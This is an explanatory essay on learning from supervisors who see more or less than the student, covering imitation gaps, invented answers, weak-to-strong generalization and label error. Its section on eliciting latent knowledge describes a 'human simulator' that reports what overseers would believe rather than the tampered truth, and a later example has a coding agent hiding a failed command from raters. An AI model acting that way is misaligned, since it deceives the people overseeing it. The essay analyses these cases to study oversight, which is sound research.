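A supervisor's own success does not guarantee that the student will improve at all. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove this in *PAST* for a supervisor that sees the student's complete attempt, including the tokens after the one it is judging. In their proof, the supervisor coordinates its advice by looking at one of those later tokens.

Coin flips give a simple example. The task is to write T digits, each 0 or 1, and an attempt succeeds if all the digits match. The student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability 2 × (1/2)^T = 2^(1−T), or one time in 512 for ten digits. The supervisor looks at the student's last digit and recommends it at every position. Anyone who followed this advice throughout would always succeed.

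The student, however, has seen only its earlier digits, which reveal nothing about the last one. The last digit is 1 half of the time, so the supervisor's advice at every position averages out to writing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The student already does that, so even perfect training would leave its divergence from the supervisor at one bit per digit.

The student could solve this task without any hidden information by writing 1 every time. The supervisor's advice is useless because the right digit in one attempt cancels out the right digit in another. Feng and colleagues also show that for the advice to help, it must on average favor tokens that make success more likely if the student continues as it did before.

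### Statements with nothing behind them

When the student writes text, a gap in its information can become a false statement. An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains this with the rule for averaging over a hidden fact h:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h).

A person who demonstrates a task and already knows the relevant facts rarely asks about them. A model that copies this person will ask just as rarely and fill in the missing facts with guesses, because writing a text x with probability P(x) is equivalent to guessing h, the facts the person observed, and then writing as someone who had observed them would. The essay stresses that this failure is silent, because nothing in the output shows which facts the model guessed.

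Radiology reports carry this risk because a radiologist may write "decreased pulmonary edema" after looking at an earlier scan, as the chest X-ray comparison showed. If half of the reports on a certain kind of film compare it with an earlier one, a network trained to write reports from single films will learn to make such comparisons half of the time for such films, even when the patient has never had an X-ray before. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from self-distillation, in which a trained model referred to a "reference solution" that only its supervisor had seen.

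John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. In The Decoder's account, he described fine-tuning, the later training on example answers, as teaching a model what to do with facts it already has. A model that knows the genre of Star Wars learns from an example about it to give answers it knows. But if the model has never come across the title of the film about Han Solo, training it on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer without knowing. The people who write the examples usually can't tell whether the model knows the answer. Schulman predicted the same problem for small models trained on the answers of larger ones.

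Suppose the student has narrowed the title down to ten equally likely candidates. The best imitation of the supervisor gives each a probability of 10%, which is perfectly calibrated, but whichever title the student writes down will be wrong nine times out of ten. The student gives "I don't know" a probability of zero because no supervisor ever needed to say it, just as no supervisor needed to look in the two-door example.

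The reverse problem arises when the supervisor knows less than the student. The Decoder reports Schulman's claim that training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information, though he is talking about wrong labels rather than less informed labelers. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that a model copying a less knowledgeable person will collect information it doesn't need and then ignore it, so its decisions will be as poor as the person's. The essay describes this as less dangerous than inventing facts, but warns that it can hide what a model is able to do. It adds that differences in skill have the same effects as differences in information. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies will use a calculator too rarely.

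Both arguments rest on the averaging rule rather than on an experiment, and invented answers may have other causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on work that is also theoretical, Vempala argues that the first stage of training already encourages invented answers and that later training makes this worse by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better even if the labelers know exactly what the model knows.

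The two explanations are compatible but call for different fixes. Schulman wanted examples in which the model expresses doubt or admits a mistake, followed by reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Vempala's argument implies that the reinforcement learning works only if the scoring makes expressing doubt worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer earns 0, then a guess with a chance p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

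### Restricting the supervisor

One remedy is to withhold the extra information from the supervisor too. A supervisor who doesn't know which door is safe has to look, and the student can copy the looking. According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), the imitation gap closes if, once the student's observation is known, the rest of the supervisor's observation has no effect on the supervisor's action. The conditional mutual information between that action and the rest of the observation is then zero.

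In one of Mammadov and colleagues' navigation tasks, the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn around to find its way, while the supervisor sees every neighboring cell and never needs to turn. Their method, RAIL, maps both observations to a representation that keeps only what they share, and the supervisor learns to act from that representation alone. They had to prevent the supervisor's rewards from changing the representation, because otherwise information that only the supervisor could see returned to it. In their simulations, RAIL narrowed the gap between supervisor and student and beat strong alternatives. Weihs and colleagues also found, in a two-dimensional version of their corridor, that students learned better policies from supervisors whose field of view was closest to the students' own.

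Partly restricting what the supervisor sees can also help. Zhang used one supervisor that saw the first half of the reference solution and another that saw all of it. The student learned mainly from the first, with an adjustable correction from the second. This reduced information leaks by 21.7% compared with the fully informed supervisor, and raised average scores on mathematics, programming, science and medical questions by 2.3 points. Some leaks remained, as one would expect, since even half a solution is more than the student will have.

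### Supervising only where the student can follow

A fully informed supervisor may still be useful in situations where its extra information makes no difference. Weihs and colleagues identify these situations by training a second network to reproduce the supervisor's actions from the student's observations alone. The student imitates the supervisor where this network succeeds and learns from rewards where it fails. In the two-door example, the network could not predict which door the supervisor would open, so the student would learn from rewards there and could discover the window. The method outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a set of thirteen tasks.

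Hossain and colleagues use correct answers as a rough substitute for this test. Their method, OASIS, generates eight attempts per problem and supervises only the shortest one with a correct final answer. It beat ordinary self-distillation by 0.59, 1.86 and 3.05 points at the three model sizes, so its gain over the untrained model stayed between 3.2 and 3.8 points. Avoiding the imitation gap may not explain all of this improvement over self-distillation. The selected attempts are short and complete, whereas most ordinary attempts break off before an answer, so the model cannot learn from them how to finish. OASIS also has to generate more text, and the model learns nothing from problems on which all eight attempts fail.

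Feng and colleagues keep the failed attempts and change the supervisor. They train it to correct failed attempts while staying close to what the student would have written, and to leave correct attempts alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 48.4 on average, compared with 42.8 for ordinary self-distillation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 2.6 to 8.3 points. This suggests that supervising failed attempts can help if the corrections stay close to what the student would have written, though the result comes from a single model size.

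### Letting the student act

Recorded demonstrations can also teach a student to misread its own behavior. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a game in which one of five levers is correct for the whole round. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but is sometimes wrong. The student starts without knowing the correct lever but could work it out from enough signals.

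In the recordings, the expert's pulls are excellent evidence about the correct lever. A student that learned only from them treats its own pulls as the same kind of evidence. Suppose the expert is right 99% of the time, the signal is right 80% of the time, and the student pulls a lever at random and gets the signal for "wrong". The chance that this lever is correct is really 0.2/(0.2 + 4 × 0.8), or about 6%. If the student reasons as if the expert had pulled it, the chance appears to be

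(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.0025 × 0.8) ≈ 96%.

The student pulls the same lever again, and each repetition makes it more certain. In some of Swamy and colleagues' simulations, students trained on recordings were still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. Small changes in the error rates could determine whether they recovered. Students recovered under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes, because an error-prone expert's pulls are weaker evidence.

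Students that acted during training learned to ignore their own pulls and rely on the signals. They matched the expert in the long run whenever the signals carried any information. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee also requires that early mistakes can be undone, which is true in this game but not when the mistake is opening a dangerous door.

Acting is enough here because every pull produces a signal. At the two doors, however, the informed supervisor would keep telling the student to open a door without looking, no matter how long the student practiced. The student needs another reason to look, such as a reward for the final outcome. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) notes that many earlier remedies require such rewards during training. Its own method instead uses the designers' prior beliefs about the cost of exploring to weigh exploration against copying the expert wherever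 the expert's behavior doesn't show the student what to do.

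## What does a student learn from a supervisor who sees less?

If the two observers in the coin example swap views, the supervisor sees only A and the student sees both coins. The supervisor knows that Y is 1 only when both coins show 1. It labels each case with its best estimate of Y, which is 0.5 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0.

| A | B | Y | Supervisor's label | Student's prediction after training | Squared error |
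|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The student sees both coins, so it could predict Y without error. But every case with A = 1 has the label 0.5, whatever B shows, so a flexible student learns to predict 0.5 there. Its mean squared error is 1/8. This error is avoidable, whereas the student in the original example had the same error but could not have done better because it saw only A.

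The student still learns E[L | X], as the averaging argument predicts, but this average no longer equals E[Y | X]. The supervisor's input Z is now part of the student's input X, so cases with the same X also have the same Z and get the same label. This means that E[L | X] = L, and the student learns to copy the supervisor.

If the label is the supervisor's best estimate, L = E[Y | Z], the student's squared error splits into two parts:

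E[(Y − L)²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | Z])²].

The first part is the student's irreducible error, and the second is the error added by copying. In the original example they were 1/8 and 0, and after the exchange they are 0 and 1/8. More labels of the same kind reduce neither part, because they only repeat the four values that one example of each row already provides.

### A calibrated supervisor

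The supervisor in this example is perfectly calibrated, because half of the cases it labels 0.5 turn out to be 1 and none of the cases it labels 0 do. The student that copies it is perfectly calibrated too. Calibration requires only that predictions be right on average among cases with the same prediction, so even a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated.

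An auditor could expose the problem by splitting the 0.5 cases by B, since Y always equals B in those cases. An auditor who sees only A cannot do this and will find nothing wrong with either the supervisor or the student.

The student does worse if the supervisor must answer 0 or 1 and answers 1 whenever A is 1. The student then inherits the error of 1/4 already worked out for that rule, and the label is wrong every time A is 1 and B is 0. Guarantees for noisy labels whose error rate varies between inputs usually require the rate to stay below one half everywhere. Diochnos points out that labels from a previously trained model can be wrong more than half the time in some regions. A supervisor with a blind spot can break the requirement in the same way.

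The student can't tell from the labels in which direction B matters. If Y were instead 1 when A shows 1 and B shows 0, a supervisor who sees only A would give the same labels as before, and the student would see the same coins equally often, but the right predictions in the last two rows would be swapped. No training method that uses only X and L can tell these two worlds apart. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general version for students that learn by linear methods. In their example, two worlds have the same inputs and the same supervisors' predictions, but one supervisor's student has a mean squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in the first world and 3 lower in the second. Even unlimited unlabeled data cannot show which world is the real one. In the coin example, a single true label for a case with A = 1 would show it.

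### Best guesses as data

Economists have studied the same kind of label in surveys. The textbook model of measurement error treats a reported value as the truth plus unrelated noise. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider reports that are optimal predictions of the truth from limited information. In the working-paper version (2000), they have in mind respondents who know that they don't know the answer and take the question as a request for their best estimate.

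When a respondent reports a best guess, the error is uncorrelated with the report but correlated with the truth. If high reports tended to be too high, the respondent could improve them by lowering them, so a best guess has no such pattern. The error is correlated with the truth because the truth includes something the respondent missed. When the missing part is large and positive, the truth tends to be high and the report is too low.

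Now let A and B be independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the truth be Y = A + B. A supervisor who sees only A reports A, because the best guess for B is 0. The error, report minus truth, is −B, which has covariance 0 with the report and −1 with the truth.

Now train a student on these reports by linear regression. If the student sees only the sum A + B, the slope it learns is

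Cov(A, A + B) / Var(A + B) = 1/2.

The right answer is the sum, but the student predicts half of it. Hyslop and Imbens describe this effect as a bias towards 0 when the mismeasured variable is the outcome of the regression. With one variable, the slope equals Var(L)/Var(Y), the share of the variance in the truth that the supervisor's information explains. If the student sees A and B separately, it fits the reports perfectly by giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.

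Purely random error behaves differently. Let the label be Y + U, where U has variance 1 and is unrelated to A and B. These labels are just as inaccurate as the best guesses, but the slope on the sum stays at 1, and a student that sees both parts gives each a weight of 1. The noise makes the estimates less precise in a small sample, but this effect disappears in a large one.

| Label | Mean squared error of the label | Student sees only the sum | Student sees A and B |
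|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from A | 1 | predicts half the sum, error 0.5 | predicts A, error 1 |
| Truth plus random error | 1 | predicts the sum, error 0 | predicts the sum, error 0 |

With best-guess labels, the student that sees more detail does worse. The student that sees only the sum can't copy the supervisor, because it can't separate A from B. The supervisor's error, −B, is the sum of −(A + B)/2, which this student can compute from its input, and (A − B)/2, which it can't. Each part has variance 1/2, and the student inherits only the first. Li and Cai prove that a linear student generally inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

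The errors of the student that sees the sum are also easier to repair. This student ranks all cases correctly, and doubling its predictions makes them exact. The student that sees A and B has ignored B, so rescaling its predictions cannot recover B's contribution.

Something similar can happen when a developer trains a model to predict people's ratings of a coding agent's work. If the raters read only the agent's closing summary, giving the model the full record of the agent's actions along with the summary may not help, because the model can fit the ratings using the summary alone.

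Corrections for random error can make best-guess labels worse. Random error biases the slope when the noisy measure is the explanatory variable. Regressing Y on Y + U gives a slope of 2/3 instead of 1, which is why *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) recommends testing a noisily measured variable as the outcome instead. The usual correction is to use an instrumental variable, such as a second noisy measurement W = Y + V with unrelated noise V, and estimate the slope as Cov(Y, W)/Cov(L, W). With L = Y + U, this gives the correct slope of 1. With best-guess labels, L = A, ordinary regression of Y on L already gives the correct slope, and the instrument changes it to 2. The working paper warns that instruments can introduce bias in this way, and calculates that realistic amounts of error leave a wide range of possible estimates for the financial return to education. Before choosing a correction,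 an analyst therefore has to know what the respondents knew.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues compared several kinds of supervisor error in an appendix to their weak-to-strong work. One experiment comes closest to the coins because it limits the supervisor's information rather than its ability.

For this experiment they ran SciQ, a set of science questions, through a mid-sized language model and recorded the features it computed internally. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k of these features. It learned from 10,000 examples with true labels and then labeled another 13,000. The students were also linear classifiers, trained on the supervisor's labels. They had access to all of the supervisor's features and more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly.

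The students improved little on their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' errors. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the training data was finite and the method slightly penalized large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the limited supervisors' labels with true labels, flipped at random to give exactly the same error rate. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels, because random flips are class-conditional noise, which averages out.

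They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor restricted to 300 features. A student with all the features recovered roughly the accuracy of the original 300-feature supervisor, as the averaging argument predicts. With 20% flips, the average label is 0.8 where the supervisor's original label was 1 and 0.2 where it was 0, so a cut-off of 0.5 restores the original labels, including the supervisor's mistakes. A student can therefore be much more accurate than its noisy labels, as this one was, without learning anything that its supervisor lacked.

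Another experiment trained full language models on ordinary language tasks. For each task, Burns and colleagues took the true labels and flipped the same number in different places:

- at random;
- on the longest prompts;
- on the shortest prompts;
- where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident;
- where that strong model was most confidently correct.

They compared these with labels from a real small model with the same error rate. PGR varied widely between the sets, even though all were equally accurate.

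How quickly students picked up the errors in their labels also depended on the kind of error. Students trained on a small model's labels often generalized well at first and picked up the errors later. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students picked them up much faster, presumably because "give the opposite answer if the text is long" is an easy rule to add. When labels were flipped at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

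In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt stating what it thought the answer was. The prompt then asked the student for its own view, and the labels stayed the same. Average PGR fell to 0.002, with an uncertainty of 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. They also tried a training method that rewards the student for confident predictions even when these contradict the labels. Its average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although it still helped on several tasks. Since the added sentence told the student only what the supervisor believed, the drops came from making the supervisor easier to imitate.

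A student can also copy its supervisor without being set up to do so. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited training data, a student that just fits the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. In practice, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points when the task was to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, and by 15 points on language tasks. Finding that moment requires true labels, so these gains measure the damage from copying but don't provide a way to prevent it.

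### Which of these errors do people make?

None of these experiments used labels from people. Burns and colleagues say that random errors are easy to overcome but very unlike the errors people will make when they supervise superhuman models. They suspect that students will copy human errors more easily than small models' errors. In their main experiments, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, perhaps because pretrained models find it hard to fit one another's mistakes. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say.

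Human labels contain both random slips and errors on hard items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that annotators also differ in reliability and may answer differently on different occasions. Slips will mostly average out, and so will differences between annotators if they receive items at random and the student doesn't know who labeled what. But an item that misleads almost everyone through features the student can see produces a simulatable error. The share of each kind of error probably differs from task to task, and we can't infer it from a supervisor's overall accuracy.

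Later studies have tested the importance of error structure in other settings rather than repeating the appendix. The closest is *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026), which used a model trained on medical images and captions to label three image collections, then trained smaller image networks on those labels. For comparison, it trained the same networks on labels with random errors at an equal rate.

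| Images | ROC-AUC with the model's labels, compared with random errors at the same rate | Expert labels beyond which adding the model's labels did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 0.09 to 0.11 lower | about 100 |
| Skin lesions | 0.08 to 0.20 lower | 20 to 50 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.03 to 0.04 higher | 250 to 500 |

Two of the three collections matched the derivation's prediction. On tissue slides, six student networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters all reached a ROC-AUC between 0.841 and 0.865 when most labels came from the model, so a larger student did not overcome the labeler's errors. But Burns and colleagues' models differ in training compute by a factor of up to ten million, and this elevenfold range in size is too narrow to rule out gains from a far stronger student.

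For chest X-rays, the model's errors were less harmful than random ones. Xu and colleagues explain that the model gave a coarse judgment of normal or abnormal, which the group applied to all 15 categories. An abnormal film is more likely to show any given disease, so even a label that is wrong about the disease gives useful information about the film. The same shortcut failed for the category "no finding", where the labels had a ROC-AUC of 0.284. They ranked most pairs of films in the wrong order, as one would expect if a score for "abnormal" were used for "normal". Whether predictable errors are worse than random errors at the same rate therefore depends on which distinctions the labels preserve.

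*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a larger contrast on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy was 85.35% when the wrong labels were random and 40.72% when each was the next class in the list. But this result has a simpler explanation than copying. With random errors, half of the labels on cat pictures are still "cat", and each of the nine other classes gets about 6%. With systematic errors, half are "cat" and half are "deer", so the student cannot tell from the labels which is right. The errors also depend only on a picture's true class, so the experiment is little evidence about supervisors who lack information.

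Whether an error does harm also depends on the student. *SIMIT* (2026), a method for vision-language models that improve themselves, measures how far wrong labels coincide with questions the model already gets wrong. It argues that errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged, but errors that match the model's own failures reinforce them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the standard weak-to-strong design with 12 pairs of openly available models and 15 language tasks to test whether the similarity of supervisor and student predicts the gain. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that differences in what the two models know matter, as well as the supervisor's accuracy. The usual theoretical explanation, given for instance in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), is that students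 correct the supervisor's mistakes when they cannot fit them without making additional errors.

### The human simulator

In the cases so far, the student copied its supervisor because the labels were wrong or incomplete. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a student may learn to imitate its supervisor even when every training label is right.

They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. To predict well, it must represent what is happening in the room, including any tampering with the camera. The owners see only the video and the list of actions, which may be too complicated for them to follow. They therefore train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's representation of the room to answer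 questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple situations in which people can be confident of the answer.

Two very different reporters could result. The direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer. In a simplified version, people believe that the diamond is safe whenever the video shows it:

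| Video shows the diamond | Hidden tampering | Diamond is safe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes |

If the training set contains only situations like the first two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same training loss. We can't use the averaging argument to choose between them, because it covers only the kinds of case that occur in training. They differ in the third row, where the owners most need an honest answer and the human simulator gives the answer the owners would have given.

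Suppose a few cases like the third row enter the training set, and the people labeling them say the diamond is safe. The human simulator reproduces these labels and the direct translator does not, so training favors the simulator. In the coin notation, the simulator computes E[L | X], which training on these labels rewards.

Christiano and colleagues think that developers can keep such errors rare enough. They argue that if the honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn its task, the error rate only has to be well below one in 10,000. If it needed a billion examples, the rate would have to be about one in a billion. One of their suggestions is to penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. Training would then no longer reward the student for copying hesitation or arbitrary choices, but it would still reward copying confident mistakes,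 and people who see a diamond on a screen tend to be confident that it is there.

They consider the tie between the two reporters a more basic obstacle than errors in the data. As they read Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the problem earlier, he puts more weight on the errors, at least for very powerful systems. They reply, in part, that it makes sense to work on the tie first. A training method that favored the honest reporter on perfect data would also tolerate some errors, and nobody can say how many until such a method exists.

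With perfect data, the outcome depends on which reporter the training process finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues find it initially plausible that the direct translator would be easier to find, since the predictor already represents the facts and the reporter only has to express them. But the predictor may represent the world in terms very unlike human ones, such as what occupies each point in space. Translating "the diamond" into those terms could be harder than modeling how a person interprets a video. The predictor may also already contain a model of human reasoning that the reporter could reuse.

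This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues look for any coherent situation in which a training method fails, without estimating how likely that situation is, and they deliberately simplify the predictor's reasoning. Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's opinion in the prompt and showed that students do imitate the supervisor when imitation is easy enough. But their labels contained errors, so copying the labels also gave the lowest training loss. The experiment does not show which reporter a student would learn if both fitted the labels equally well.

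One proposal for breaking the tie is to reward reporters during training if their answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers should vary less because it ignores much of what the predictor represents. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of such proposals, gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. In the coin example, the student would stop answering 0.5 when A is 1 and instead answer 0 or 1 according to some irrelevant detail of its input. Its answers would vary and depend on things the supervisor cannot see, but they would contain no more information about B than before.

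## How can a student become more accurate than a supervisor who sees less?

A student that fits every label repeats every mistake in them. To become more accurate than its supervisor, it has to disagree with some labels, and most of those labels have to be wrong. In 2023 Burns and colleagues found that large language models often do this without any special training method. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, where the student learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks to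 human oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

Several things can keep a student from fitting its labels. It may be able to express only certain rules, or pretraining, its earlier general training, may have made some rules much easier to find than others. Regularization may penalize extreme solutions, training may stop early, or the loss may reward confident answers that contradict the labels. Any of these can also keep the student from fitting correct labels, so they help only if the errors are harder to fit.

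### A student that cannot copy

Suppose again that the supervisor sees only coin A, and labels a case 0.5 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0. The student sees both coins but can only predict multiples of their product, AB, so it predicts some number c when both coins are 1, and 0 otherwise. It can't fit the label of 0.5 when A is 1 and B is 0, because it has to predict 0 there. The label is also 0.5 when both coins are 1, and the student fits it by setting c to 0.5.

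| A | B | Y | Supervisor's label | Student's prediction | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean | | | | | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The student's error is half the supervisor's. The gain of 1/16 equals the misfit, which is the average disagreement between the student's predictions and its labels, measured here by squared differences.

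If the student can also use A, it can predict any combination aA + cAB. It then learns a = 0.5 and c = 0, which fits the labels exactly. The misfit and the gain both fall to zero, so this more flexible student is less accurate than the one that couldn't use A.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this result for squared error. They assume that the student finds the best fit to the labels within some class of functions, that the class contains the truth, and that it is convex. A class is convex if every weighted average of two functions in it also belongs to it. Write f for the student's prediction. Then

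E[(L − Y)²] = E[(L − f)²] + E[(f − Y)²] + 2E[(L − f)(f − Y)].

The proof has to show that the last term is not negative. Since the class is convex and contains both f and Y, it also contains f + t(Y − f), which lies a fraction t of the way from the student's prediction to the truth. But f is the best fit in the class, so this other function cannot fit the labels any better:

E[(L − f − t(Y − f))²] ≥ E[(L − f)²].

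Multiplying out, canceling the common term and dividing by t gives

2E[(L − f)(f − Y)] + tE[(Y − f)²] ≥ 0.

As t shrinks towards zero, the second term disappears, so the first cannot be negative. It follows that

E[(f − Y)²] ≤ E[(L − Y)²] − E[(L − f)²].

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The gain can be larger than the misfit. For example, if c had to be at least 0.8, the student would choose 0.8, and the gain would be 0.115 with a misfit of 0.085.

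Pretraining shapes the class of functions the student can learn. Charikar and colleagues treat a pretrained model as having already turned its raw input into useful features. Fine-tuning then learns a simple combination of those features, often by adjusting only the last layer. Linear combinations of fixed features form a convex class. A well-pretrained student resembles the one that has AB as a feature and lacks A, because its features make the truth easy to express and the supervisor's mistakes hard to express.

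In their simulations, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. They also had small models supervise a much larger one in predicting properties of molecules. In their published averages for one of these datasets, the gain was smaller than the misfit for all eight supervisors, by between 0.04 and 0.17, while the students' errors were between 1.07 and 1.24. A second theorem allows for such shortfalls when the features cannot quite express the truth or when there are few labels.

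The original proof covers only squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Classes of neural networks are usually not convex, so the paper also covers students that average k strong models. The same result holds for them, with an extra error that shrinks to zero as k grows.

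### When disagreement makes things worse

The theorem fails if the class does not contain the truth. In the other world from the previous section, Y is 1 when A shows 1 and B shows 0, but the labels are the same. The student therefore learns 0.5AB again, with the same misfit of 1/16. It predicts 0 where the truth is 1, and 0.5 in one case where the truth is 0. Its mean squared error is (1 + 0.25)/4 = 5/16, compared with 1/8 for the supervisor. The same training therefore makes the student's error 1/16 lower than the supervisor's in one world and 3/16 higher in the other.

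In the first world, then, the student learned only the scale of the answer from its labels. The rest, including how the answer depends on B, came from the restriction to multiples of AB.

Charikar and colleagues produced the same reversal in simulation by making the supervisor the model with the better features. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost rather than gained. They saw the reversal again when they kept the larger model as the student but gave both models much less pretraining data, because the larger model then learned worse features than the smaller one. Researchers can compute the misfit without true labels, but they need some knowledge of the truth to tell whether it is a gain or a loss.

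Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both assumptions about the class. They treat the supervisor as random, since a different training sample would have produced a different supervisor, and they consider the average of all the supervisors that could have led to a given student. For squared error, their bound has the form

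student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2 × r × d,

where r is the square root of the student's error and d is the root-mean-square distance between the student and that average supervisor. If the student matches the average, d is zero and the misfit is pure gain. In an example with linear regression, they prove that a large enough student comes arbitrarily close to this.

In that case, the student removes the part of the supervisor's error that varies from one training run to the next. A blind spot does not vary, because a supervisor that never sees B gives the same labels every time it is retrained. The average supervisor is therefore the same as any single one. In the first coin world, r and d are both 1/4, and the bound is 1/8 − 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16. This exceeds the supervisor's own error, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain there, even though the student does improve on the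 supervisor.

### Right labels on similar examples

A student can also reject a wrong label because similar examples have correct ones. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan develop this idea for a supervisor whose errors need not be random.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 positive film reviews, which fall into ten groups of ten close paraphrases, and mislabels two reviews in each group. If the student has to give every review in a group the same answer, it matches more of the supervisor's labels by agreeing with the eight right ones than with the two wrong ones. It therefore labels all 100 reviews correctly.

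Now suppose that the 20 wrong labels fill two whole groups. The student can reproduce them and still treat similar reviews alike, as it did in the first case, so it will be wrong on those 20 reviews. Both supervisors are 80% accurate.

For a student that is perfectly consistent among neighbors, the theorem bounds its error on a class by

disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2).

Here α is the supervisor's error rate on that class, which must be below one half, and c measures how well the correctly labeled examples are connected to the mislabeled ones. Roughly, any large enough share s of the correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among at least a share cs of the mislabeled ones. When the errors are spread evenly over the groups, c is practically 1, and the bound is 0.2 − 0.1 = 10%. When the errors fill whole groups, c is 0, and the bound is the disagreement plus α, which is never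 lower than the supervisor's own error rate.

A blind spot that covers a whole region produces the second pattern. If raters read only a coding agent's summary, they may approve every run in which the agent hid a failed command. No run of this kind is then labeled correctly, so any correction would have to come from the labels on other runs. Those labels can help if the student, which reads the full record, represents a hidden failure as similar to an openly reported one, which the raters did mark down. But the student may instead represent it as similar to a successful run with an equally positive summary, and then the labels can't correct the mistake.

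Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label otherwise. A student that only counts words could fit these labels perfectly by using the same two words, and would learn nothing more. Their student was instead a linear classifier trained on features from a pretrained sentence model, and they measured c using machine-written paraphrases.

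| Reviews that the supervisor labeled | Estimated c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem. The student's error rate was less than half the supervisor's on negative reviews and slightly higher than the supervisor's on positive ones. On reviews the supervisor had not labeled, the student's error rate was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. These results cover one task, and the search for the lowest value of c was only approximate.

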